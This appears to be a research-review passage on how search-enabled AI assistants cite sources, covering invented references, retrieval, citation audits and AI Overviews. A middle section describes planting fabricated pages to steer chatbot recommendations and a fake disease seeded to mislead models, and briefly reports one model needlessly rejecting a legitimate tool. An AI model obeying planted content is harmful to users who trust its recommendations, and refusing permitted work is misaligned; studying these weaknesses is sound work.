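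Gaps in the Wayback Machine can make Rao and colleagues' rates of invented addresses too high, although they cite those gaps as one reason to call the rates "conservative lower bounds". If the archive never copied a real page and the page then went offline, their method counts its address as invented, as their own footnote concedes. They also write that gaps can make an invented address look merely out of date, which is backwards, since a gap can't supply a copy of a page that never existed. The footnote also mentions addresses that blocked the researchers' program, which they didn't count as dead. When they tried 383 such addresses from the larger set in a real browser, 16% opened, but 84% still showed a paywall or some other barrier. Some of those could be invented, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too low if a website answers a wrong address with a "not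 found" message that the program mistakes for a normal page. The rates are reasonable estimates, but the true ones could be lower or higher.

The researchers also tried to reduce dead links by writing a short program, urlhealth, that tests an address and looks for an archived copy. They let three models use it while answering 435 of the experts' questions. By their count, the share of links that were dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

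The claim that all three ended below 1% is doubtful. GPT-5.1's 0.6% seems to cover only pages that once existed, and another 1.8% of its final addresses were probably invented, for a total of 2.4%. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of each model's addresses, and when the researchers tried a sample of such addresses in a browser, about one in nine was dead. The improvement is still large, but it depends on the model. The smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of its links stayed dead. Urlhealth tests only whether a page exists, so a model could satisfy it by substituting any working page.

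Some academic search tools avoid the problem by not letting the model write references. The model cites a numbered record from the search results, and ordinary code checks the number and fills in the details. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found some wrong details but no invented works. The test was small and informal, but this is the result the design should produce.

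### Invented references in published papers

Some invented references end up in published papers, and two large audits in 2026 tried to count them. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published one in The Lancet. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that they examined 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. A program looked up the identifier in each reference and compared the title on record with the cited title. If the two didn't match, it searched four catalogues for the cited title, and if none had it, the reference counted as fabricated.

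The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 by 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references in papers on PubMed Central and on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, three servers where researchers post papers before peer review. A small share of titles always fails to match, because of typing errors or works that catalogues miss, and that share was stable until late 2022. They treated the rise since then as the share of invented references, without trying to identify which individual ones were invented. By August 2025 this share had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which specialises in social science and law. Assuming these trends continued to December, they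 estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025.

That is 36 times the Lancet total, and the wider range of papers explains only part of the difference. In PubMed Central alone, the estimate by Zhao, Wang and colleagues implies roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers in August 2025, while Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 at the end of that year. Most of this gap must come from how they counted. The Lancet audit could check only references with a usable identifier, about 77% of the total. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so the audit must have missed many, catching only those whose references carried another work's identifier.

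The larger figure is less certain than its precision suggests, because it depends on the assumption that ordinary mismatches would have stayed at their old level. If authors have begun to cite more software, new preprints or other things that catalogues cover badly, the method counts those as inventions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues regard their figure as a minimum, and one of their rules does make it too low, because they accept a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it. Authors copy references from one another, so an invented work can pass that test, and the researchers found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them.

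Neither audit can show that a chatbot produced a particular reference. Topaz and colleagues point out that paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers, also produce fake references, and that the rise could partly reflect changes in which journals PubMed Central includes. In one surgical journal, they found 15 fabricated references across 11 papers by the same two core authors. But paper mills can use chatbots too, so a fake reference from a paper mill may still have come from a chatbot.

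The evidence that AI is the main cause is fairly strong. On arXiv, the fields and papers with more signs of AI writing also had more apparently invented references. The timing fits less well, because in both audits the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to the time journals take to publish, but that can't be the whole explanation, because preprints appear much faster and the rise in them began at the same time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that the rise came with newer assistants that search for literature and compile references automatically.

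AI conferences have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that ACL, one of the three conferences, found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers during its final checks in 2026. Rao and colleagues summarise a study by Samar Ansari of 100 fabricated references in 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari classed 66 as total fabrications and 27 as partly corrupted, and four misused a real identifier. All 100 had more than one fault, but their titles often suited the subject, which may be why reviewers missed them.

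### How arXiv and the journals responded

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit unchecked AI output, including invented references. According to 404 Media, they are banned for a year, and after that arXiv will take only those of their papers that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence". CERN Courier (2026) reported that arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers and also takes complaints from readers. Times Higher Education headlined its article *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv had been getting past its moderators.

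In October arXiv also limited each author to two submissions a month, a measure that targets low-quality papers in general, not references. Gault (2026) reported that submissions had doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that volunteer moderators could not keep up. Submissions still rose to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

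Journals have moved more slowly. Retraction Watch reported that by February 2026 publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers that Topaz and colleagues flagged. In a commentary on the audit, two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argued for retracting any paper with an invented reference. Topaz would retract a paper only if its conclusions depend on such references, as they might in one review where 18 of 30 references were fake. For the 91% of affected papers with only one or two invented references, a correction may be enough. That seems proportionate if the reference is incidental, but someone has to judge what each one was supporting.

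Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references automatically before peer review. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it already sends papers with suspicious references back to their authors, and PLOS told the site that it was looking into screening. But the available programs raise many false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, started with 464 suspect references and could confirm only 30 as invented. Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones, so an editor who rejected papers based only on its results would turn away many careful authors.

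## How an assistant with search finds and chooses its pages

Lewis, Perez and colleagues named retrieval-augmented generation in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. For each question, a retriever picked the best-matching passages. A language model with 400 million weights read the question alongside each passage in turn, and the program combined the results into one answer. The system answered 44.5% of a standard set of questions correctly. The best model working from memory answered 36.6% correctly, even though it had 11 billion weights.

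That system searched an unchanging encyclopedia once per question. In today's assistants, the model decides whether to search the web, writes the queries, reads the results and can then search again. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of accuracy tests from Google, found that 15 models made between three and five searches per question on average.

### Whether to search, and for what

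Sometimes a model answers from memory when it should have searched. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, updated with tests from August 2026) tested four models on 288 questions about things that had changed since their training, such as who currently runs a company. The models could search, but the prompt didn't tell them to. They searched for 88% to 94% of the questions and got all the others wrong. A reader would see a former chief executive described as the current one, probably with no link to a source.

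Searching can also do harm when a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, asked nine models questions such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" A search query based on that question carries the same false premise, and few web pages mention that tigers don't lay eggs. With search on, the share of unanswerable questions that the models rightly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The average for the other eight fell only slightly, from 52.7% to 50.2%.

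Whether a model declines to answer depends heavily on the documents it retrieves. When every retrieved document indicated that the question had no answer, six of the models declined at least 89% of the time. When every document seemed to support an answer, they declined less than 20% of the time. Only 13% to 22% of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer.

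A model can also write a bad search query. One model in Kale's tests was asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. It searched for "OKF CEO", leaving out the year, and named a later chief executive. Bad queries accounted for 50% to 60% of the errors that annotators examined on questions about past facts. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a search agent accepts a true answer to a related question without checking that it fits the original one. The mistake is easy to miss because the linked page is real and accurate.

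### Indexing and ranking

A search engine looks through an index, a stored record of pages that its software has already visited. If a page isn't in the index, no query will find it. When the best page is missing, the assistant relies on worse ones, and the reader has no sign that a better one exists. An old newspaper page, like the one that dates the Marley museum, may be online only as an image, with no text to index.

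The older way to rank pages is to match words. A page scores higher if it contains more of the query's words, and rare words such as "Marley" count for more than common ones such as "house". This works well for names, but it misses pages that use different words from the query. For example, "Prime minister cuts ribbon at 56 Hope Road" shares no words with "When did Bob Marley's house become a museum?"

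Vector similarity can find such pages. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and is trained to give related texts similar vectors. To compare a query with a passage, the program multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the products. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three invented ones. The vector for the question about Marley's house is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

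| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister cuts ribbon at 56 Hope Road | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96 |
| Review of a Marley concert | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.64 |
| Opening hours of a bakery | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36 |

The passage about the ribbon-cutting ranks first, as it should. But the score measures only how closely a passage's subject matches the query's, so a passage that dates the museum to 1987 would have almost the same vector as one that dates it to 1986, and would rank about as high.

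A page that matches the query well can also be out of date. Asked who was president of Mozambique in 1996, a model in Kale's tests wrote a good query but relied on a 1975 New York Times article about the country's first president, Samora Machel, who died in 1986. It gave the reader a wrong name with a link to a reputable newspaper.

### From page to passage to answer

Systems often split pages into passages before ranking them, as Lewis and colleagues did, because a single vector can't capture everything in a long page. But splitting can separate a sentence from the context it depends on. If the travel blog about Marley's museum is split between the year of his death and the words "six years later", the second passage has no year to count from, and the model has to supply one from memory. The answer can then repeat the page's words but attach them to the wrong year or person.

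The program then adds the chosen text to the model's context, which is all the input the model has as it writes. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, saved real Google results for an experiment and found that about 30% provided only a snippet, the short summary under a link, because of paywalls and limits on automated reading. An assistant can therefore link to an article even when its model received only a line or two of it.

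A model may retrieve the right page and still give the wrong answer. One of Kale's models, asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, retrieved a list of host cities that included Paris in 2024 but answered Tokyo. This was the rarest kind of failure, at 11% to 17% of the examined errors on past facts. It is also the easiest for a reader to catch, since the linked page contradicts the answer.

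One possible cause is that the model's memory overrides the page. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this conflict from contradictions between pages, like those about the Marley museum, and from inconsistencies within the model's memory, where its answer changes with the wording of the question.

Experiments on whether models follow their memory or a passage that contradicts it have had very different results, which *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in a passage with a different one, models still gave their remembered answer 47% of the time. In another experiment, which used fluent passages supporting a different answer, models followed the passage 96% of the time. Swapping a name can leave a passage that doesn't quite make sense, which gives a model some reason to discount it.

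According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models rely on memory for well-known facts and on the page when they are less certain. That is usually sensible, but *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents are least likely to change a model's answer on facts that change over time, which are the facts people most need search for.

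The opposite failure can be worse. *Three Regimes* describes an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on questions it could answer from memory and 33.7% when given plausible but conflicting text.

### How much search helps

Kale also asked the same four models 783 questions about past facts, with search off and then on. The last column of the table shows their scores on the 288 questions about recent changes.

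| Model | Past facts, no search | Past facts, with search | Recent changes, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% |

The scores of the two larger models don't match the paper's own breakdown of results. For example, GPT-5 got 418 questions wrong without search according to the breakdown, but its score of 75.5% implies only 192 errors. The breakdown implies an even bigger gain from search, so there is little doubt that search helped, but the size of the gain is unclear. Claude Haiku's figures are consistent. Search corrected 295 of its wrong answers, made 33 right answers wrong, and left another 143 wrong.

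For recent changes, a simpler method worked much better than the models' built-in search. A program looked up each question on Google, and the model answered from a summary of the titles and snippets of the top two results. Scores rose by 19 to 25 percentage points, to between 85% and 91%. The program searched every time, while the models sometimes skipped searching, but that difference can explain at most 13 points of the gain. The rest presumably came from better queries or a better search engine.

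The FACTS suite tests memory and search separately. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. These differences don't measure what search adds, because the two tests use different questions and Cheng and colleagues chose each set to be hard in its own way. Cheng and colleagues do give one direct comparison, on questions that take two steps, such as finding the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. Older Gemini models got 30% of these right without search and only 38% with it.

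Search now makes Google's summaries fairly accurate on short factual questions. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) describes an audit by Oumi, which found that AI Overviews answered 91% of 4,326 searches correctly with Gemini 3, up from 85% with Gemini 2. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 without search was wrong 28% of the time. Google objected that Oumi's questions came from a benchmark that contains errors and don't resemble what people search for.

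### Planted pages and weak sources

Anyone can publish a page for an assistant to find. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that in 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg made up a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by too much screen time and eye-rubbing. They put two fake studies of it on a preprint server. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot then repeated the false information. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* (2026) reports that three researchers in India also repeated it, citing the fake studies in a journal article that was later retracted.

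The fake studies are now offline, but taking them down doesn't remove the pages that repeated them or anything a model learned from them in training. A planted page doesn't have to look scholarly, either. In February 2026 the OECD recorded a case in which ChatGPT and Gemini repeated false claims that a journalist had made up for a blog post.

Companies have a commercial reason to want AI answers to include their pages. Writing pages for this purpose is called generative engine optimisation, and it resembles websites' long-standing efforts to rank higher on Google. Chen and colleagues tested a dishonest version on 13 models. They asked for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the ten search results with pages promoting a chosen product or service. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the pages, and people then edited them.

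Text hidden in a page's code almost never worked. A single page made to look like an institution's got the product recommended 14% of the time on average. Three pages that seemed independent, such as an institution's site, a news article and a forum post, succeeded 25% of the time, and three that cited one another succeeded 37% of the time. Adding distinct sources made the attack stronger, but repeating one source or moving it up the list didn't. People also trust a claim more when several sources make it, but a language model can now write all those sources in minutes.

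Across all the attacks, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the planted product 31.4% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. But Sonnet was too cautious in a side test on software add-ons, where it rejected OpenClaw, a real system, in 8 of 10 cases even though there were no planted pages. The experiment also assumed that the planted pages would reach the top ten results, which is a large part of an attacker's work.

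*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) found much higher rates in a simulation. Models accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one of the ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98% of the time when five or more were. Accepting a claim requires less than recommending a product, which may explain part of the difference.

Language models also write web pages that aren't made as tests. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has used generative AI to publish more articles. A search could return LLMpedia's article on the Marley museum, and an assistant that used it would be relying on another model's memory.

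Ordinary weak sources are more common than planted ones. In Oumi's audit, Facebook was the second most frequent of the 5,380 sources that AI Overviews cited, and Reddit was the fourth. Facebook appeared only slightly more often with wrong answers (7%) than with right ones (5%), so a link to it is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. For some facts, such as a local club's opening hours, Facebook may be the best source.

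However, assistants can be quite good at choosing between sources. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. The questions drew on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and half were worded as if the story were true. For example, the chatbots were asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six corrected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

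The chatbots also left the false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, even though NPR graded the search results leniently, counting a page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, although Google's debunked most of the stories and only Bing's failed more than half the time. The test had only 30 questions, all in English, so it can't support fine comparisons between products.

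Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors on topics with many questionable sources and few reliable ones. There was plenty of reliable reporting to counter the monastery story, but none to counter the claims about bixonimania, because no doctor had reason to write about a disease that didn't exist.

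## How citations are attached, and whether the cited page supports the claim

After an assistant retrieves pages, a program has to connect them to the sentences of the answer, usually with small numbered links. Developers do this in several ways, and a reader can't tell from the link which one they used.

### How a link gets onto a sentence

The simplest way to attach citations is to have the model write them itself. The program numbers the retrieved pages and instructs the model to put the number of the supporting page in brackets after each statement. The model produces that number as it produces any other word. *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that this takes only one pass but depends on how well the model follows the formatting instructions. Ordinary code can reject a number that doesn't match any retrieved page, but it can't check whether page 2 contains a statement marked with a 2.

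Another way is to add the links after the model finishes writing. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a commercial service that takes an answer and up to 200 reference texts, treats each sentence as a single claim, and looks for texts that support the whole claim. A sentence that is only partly right gets no link. For example, given two texts about the film *Titanic*, the service finds no support for "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", although Winslet did star in it. Developers can raise a threshold to get fewer links with stronger support.

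This kind of matching can go wrong too. In Google Cloud's sample output, the sentence "It was released in 1997" links to a *Titanic* text that describes the story and the ship but never mentions 1997. The other *Titanic* text gives the film's release date, 19 December 1997. The error may be in the documentation rather than the service, but a reader would have to open the link to notice it.

A system can also return the exact passage it cites. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that splits each document into sentences. The model indicates which sentences it is citing, and ordinary code copies them from the document, with a page number or position. The model can't misquote the passage, and the reader can check the cited sentences instead of a whole page. But the model still chooses what to cite, so it can pick a real sentence that doesn't support the claim, or cite nothing. The feature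 also can't cite a scan without machine-readable text.

Products don't always reveal which method they use. When Gemini uses search to answer a question, it returns the answer with a list linking each stretch of text to one or more web pages. Google's guide for developers shows an answer about the Euro 2024 football final, in which the sentence giving the score links to Al Jazeera. The guide explains how to display these links, but not how the system decides which page supports which sentence.

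### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) is an early audit of AI search that defines two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Every sentence about the outside world counts towards recall, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another.

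Some citations support only part of a sentence. Liu and colleagues count such a citation towards precision if the sentence's citations together support the whole sentence and none does so alone.

Here is an invented five-sentence answer about the Marley museum, with invented pages.

| Sentence | Pages cited | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob Marley bought 56 Hope Road in 1975. | Biography (says exactly this) | Yes | 1 of 1 |
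| He lived there until he died in 1981. | Tour guide (he lived there until his death, no year); obituary (he died in 1981, no address) | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
| Rita Marley turned it into a museum, which opened in 1986. | Travel blog (Rita Marley, but 1987); family photographs (neither fact) | No | 0 of 2 |
| The prime minister cut the ribbon. | None | No | 0 of 0 |
| The museum opened on the fifth anniversary of his death. | Newspaper report (says exactly this); obituary (date of death only) | Yes | 1 of 2 |

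Three of the five sentences have full support, so citation recall is 3/5 = 60%. Four of the seven citations count, so citation precision is 4/7 = 57%. The obituary in the last row doesn't count because the newspaper report fully supports the sentence by itself.

Neither of these measures accuracy, since all five sentences are true. A system can also easily improve one measure without helping the reader much. Dropping both links from the third sentence would raise precision to 4/5 = 80%, but the sentence would still have no support. Attaching every page on the web to every sentence would give high recall but very low precision.

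In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues collected answers from four AI search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human annotators found that the citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentences they were attached to. Answers that people rated as more helpful often had less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because some engines copied closely from the pages they cited, which made the citations accurate but filled the answers with irrelevant text.

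### Pages that the model may not have used

A page can support a sentence even if the model didn't use the page to write it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and links to a page that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the page, or answered from memory and then found a page with the same answer.

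Under one definition, a citation is faithful if it meets three conditions: the cited page was among those the model had, it supports the statement, and it influenced the statement. Links that a separate search adds afterward can't meet the third condition, because the answer existed before the system found the page. Links that the model writes as it composes the answer may be faithful, but they aren't guaranteed to be.

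Wallat and colleagues tested whether adding a bare phrase to a passage could make a model cite it. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The model answered each question using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked again. A phrase with no facts around it doesn't justify a citation, but the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had earlier cited it for something else.

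The paper's abstract misleadingly summarises this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". The figure is how often the model cited a planted phrase in the condition, out of three, that most encouraged this, and ordinary citations could be much more faithful. The test also can't show that the answers came from memory. The model may have taken "Emperor penguin" from the right passage and then cited the wrong one because it contained the same words, which would still be a citation fault, but a different one from answering from memory.

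Faithfulness hardly matters to someone checking when a museum opened, since a page that gives the date is good evidence however the model arrived at its answer. It matters more with a long and difficult document, where the reader can't easily check the claim and relies on the model to have used the text properly. It also affects which pages the reader sees. A system that generates "1987" first and then looks for a matching page will find the museum's own website, and nothing in that process leads it to link to the newspaper that gives a different year.

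Adding links after an answer is written can produce better-supported answers than having the model cite as it writes. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four sets of questions and claims, mostly using a small version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Human evaluators found every claim properly backed in 78% of the answers with links added afterwards, compared with 69% of those in which the model cited as it wrote.

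Their results only partly support the consistent trade-off they describe, in which citing afterwards finds more of the right sources and citing while writing is more precise. On FEVER, a fact-checking set, the most elaborate method of citing while writing scored higher than citing afterwards for correctness (94% against 75%) and lower for coverage (27% against 74%). But on ALCE, a set of open questions, citing afterwards scored higher on both.

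The FEVER figures are also hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and they define coverage in almost the same words as recall. If coverage and recall were the same, a coverage of 27% would limit correctness to 43%, so they must differ in a way the paper doesn't explain. The effect of retrieval is clearer. On FEVER, giving the model retrieved documents raised correctness from 27% to 77% when it cited while writing.

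### Two audits of AI Overviews

Two research teams audited Google's AI Overviews in early 2026 and reported headline figures that seem to conflict. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reported that Oumi, in an analysis for the New York Times, found that 56% of the correct answers linked to pages that didn't fully support them. Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found that only 11.0% of claims lacked support in the cited pages.

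Much of the contradiction arises because the two figures use different units. Oumi's 56% is a share of answers, and an answer fails if any of its claims lacks support. The 11.0% is a share of claims. Both teams published enough to compare the two kinds of figure.

| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 4,326 trivia questions | 55,393 trending searches, which produced 7,491 overviews that the team could check |
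| Date | February 2026 | March and April 2026 |
| Text compared with the claims | Quoted fragments of the cited pages | Full text of the cited pages, plus the fragments |
| Correct answers | 91% | Not measured |
| Claims without support | 33% | 11.0% |
| Overviews with at least one unsupported claim | 56% of the correct ones | 58% of all |

The two audits' rates are very close for whole overviews, partly by coincidence, because the teams worked so differently. For single claims, Oumi's rate is still three times as high.

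One likely reason is that the teams checked claims against different text. Links in AI Overviews often point to a fragment of a page, which the browser highlights. Oumi compared claims only with those fragments and excluded overviews in which any link lacked one. If the fragment says that Rita Marley founded the museum and the next paragraph gives the year, Oumi would count the year as unsupported, while Xu and colleagues would find it. Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may use other parts of the page. Oumi's figure is more relevant to readers who look only at the highlighted words, but those who read on will find more support than it suggests.

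The questions differed as well. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI wrote to be hard for its own models. Ortiz explains in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that each question had to make either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. Xu and colleagues took their searches from Google's list of trending topics. About half concerned sport, and a widely searched match usually has plenty of pages about it, whereas few pages may answer an obscure trivia question.

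The size of the units each team checked may also have contributed to the gap. Xu and colleagues split each overview into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. Oumi sometimes calls its units sentences and sometimes claims. If a sentence contains three facts and the page lacks one of them, counting by sentence gives one failure out of one, while counting by atomic claim gives one out of three. Neither team's data show how much of the gap each difference explains. Rerunning Oumi's test on whole pages would be a good first step toward finding out.

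### What the 11% consists of

Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims. Of these, 7.0% did not appear in any cited page that the researchers could read. For example, one overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the ticketing site AXS, which none of its cited pages mentioned. A cited page contradicted another 2.7% of the claims. One overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but according to its own source, the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For another 1.4%, the cited pages contradicted each other. These last two categories, which total 4.1%, are more worrying because someone who reads only the overview can't tell that its sources conflict with it.

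Some of the 11% isn't Google's fault. Weather forecasts and school closures change by the hour, so a page may have changed by the time the researchers saved it. They also couldn't read pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, which made up 14% of the links. If those pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%.

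That is too generous, because a claim that one cited page supports and another contradicts belongs with the 1.4% where sources disagree, and would still count as unsupported. Clearing only the claims that no readable page mentioned lowers the rate to 6.7%.

Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of the cited websites and found almost no correlation (0.045) between that score and how well the pages supported the claims.

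An 11% failure rate for claims is worse for a whole answer than it sounds. If each claim has an 89% chance of support and the failures are independent, the chance that all the claims in a six-claim answer have support is

0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50.

Real overviews are longer than six claims, with 12.9 on average. At that length, independent failures would leave only about 22% of overviews fully supported. The actual figure was 41.9%, so failures tend to occur together. Some overviews are mostly unsupported, and 64 had no supported claims. Because failures cluster, a six-claim overview probably has a somewhat better than even chance of full support, but the reader doesn't know whether a given overview is one of the mostly unsupported ones.

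### Using one model to grade another

Both teams used LLM judges, language models that receive a claim and some text and return a verdict. Google objected to Oumi's use of one AI to grade another, and to the benchmark's errors and unrealistic questions. A spokesperson told Ortiz that the study had "serious holes."

The objection to the questions is reasonable. Maarten Sap, who studies language models at Carnegie Mellon University, called it "somewhat valid" but also argued that outside audits are essential. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on Google's corrected version. That answers the complaint about errors fairly well, but not the one about real searches. Errors in the benchmark's answers affect only the 91% figure, because a judge doesn't need the right answer to a question to decide whether a page supports a claim.

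It is harder to tell whether the judges are good enough. Checking 98,020 claims by hand is impractical, so an audit of this size needs a program, and trust in its results depends on how well people checked that program. Xu and colleagues had two people relabel 100 verdicts by their judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, with 20 from each of its five categories. The judge was right on 98 and too lenient on the other two, so the true rate of unsupported claims may be higher than the reported 11%. The category for clear support contains 85% of all claims, but the two people checked only 20 of its verdicts. If one in 20 claims in that category lacked support, the overall rate would rise to about 15%.

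A language model also split the overviews into claims. In a hand-checked sample of 100 overviews, it extracted 1,379 claims, 24 of them faulty, and missed 273 facts. The audit therefore covers roughly five-sixths of what the overviews stated.

Oumi tested its judge, HallOumi++, less thoroughly. It reports that on 25 accurate overviews the judge made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negative ones. That sample is too small to show that the judge is rarely wrong, and others can't test HallOumi++ themselves because Oumi hasn't released it.

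Oumi also benefits commercially from finding a serious problem with unsupported claims, because it sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, which detects them. Its account of the audit offers readers free credits to try the platform. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and the New York Times asked for the work, but it is a reason to give more weight to the Washington University audit where the two differ. Google has its own interest in the matter, and it hasn't published comprehensive accuracy figures that outsiders have verified, as David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology pointed out to Ortiz.

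Oumi found that when Google moved AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, accuracy improved, but the share of correct answers that the cited pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Perhaps the newer model has more facts stored from training and adds details that the cited pages lack. That would fit both changes, but nobody has tested it. Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May, after both audits.

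### Long reports with many links

Deep research agents may cite dozens of pages in a single report, so few readers will check them all. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested 14 models as deep research agents. Each model searched the web and wrote cited reports. The study then scored every citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was about the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence, using LLM judges for the last two.

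For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic. The third score, which the paper calls Fact Check, ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicked a link would usually reach a page on the right subject but, if the scores are right, would often not find the fact there.

But the scores depend heavily on two details of the method. The first is how much of each page the judge was given. Onweller and colleagues say they cut pages to the first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, for the topic judge. For the Fact Check judge, they mention only "the retrieved source". Their outline of the program passes the same page content to both judges, so the cut may well have applied to both. If so, any fact further down a page would count as absent and score zero. That would most affect citations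 to long documents, and research reports cite many of them.

Second, the program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences in that passage. Suppose a paragraph has four sentences and one link at the end, which supports only the last sentence. Someone who takes the link to cover only that sentence would score the paragraph one out of one, but under the program's rule it scores one out of four.

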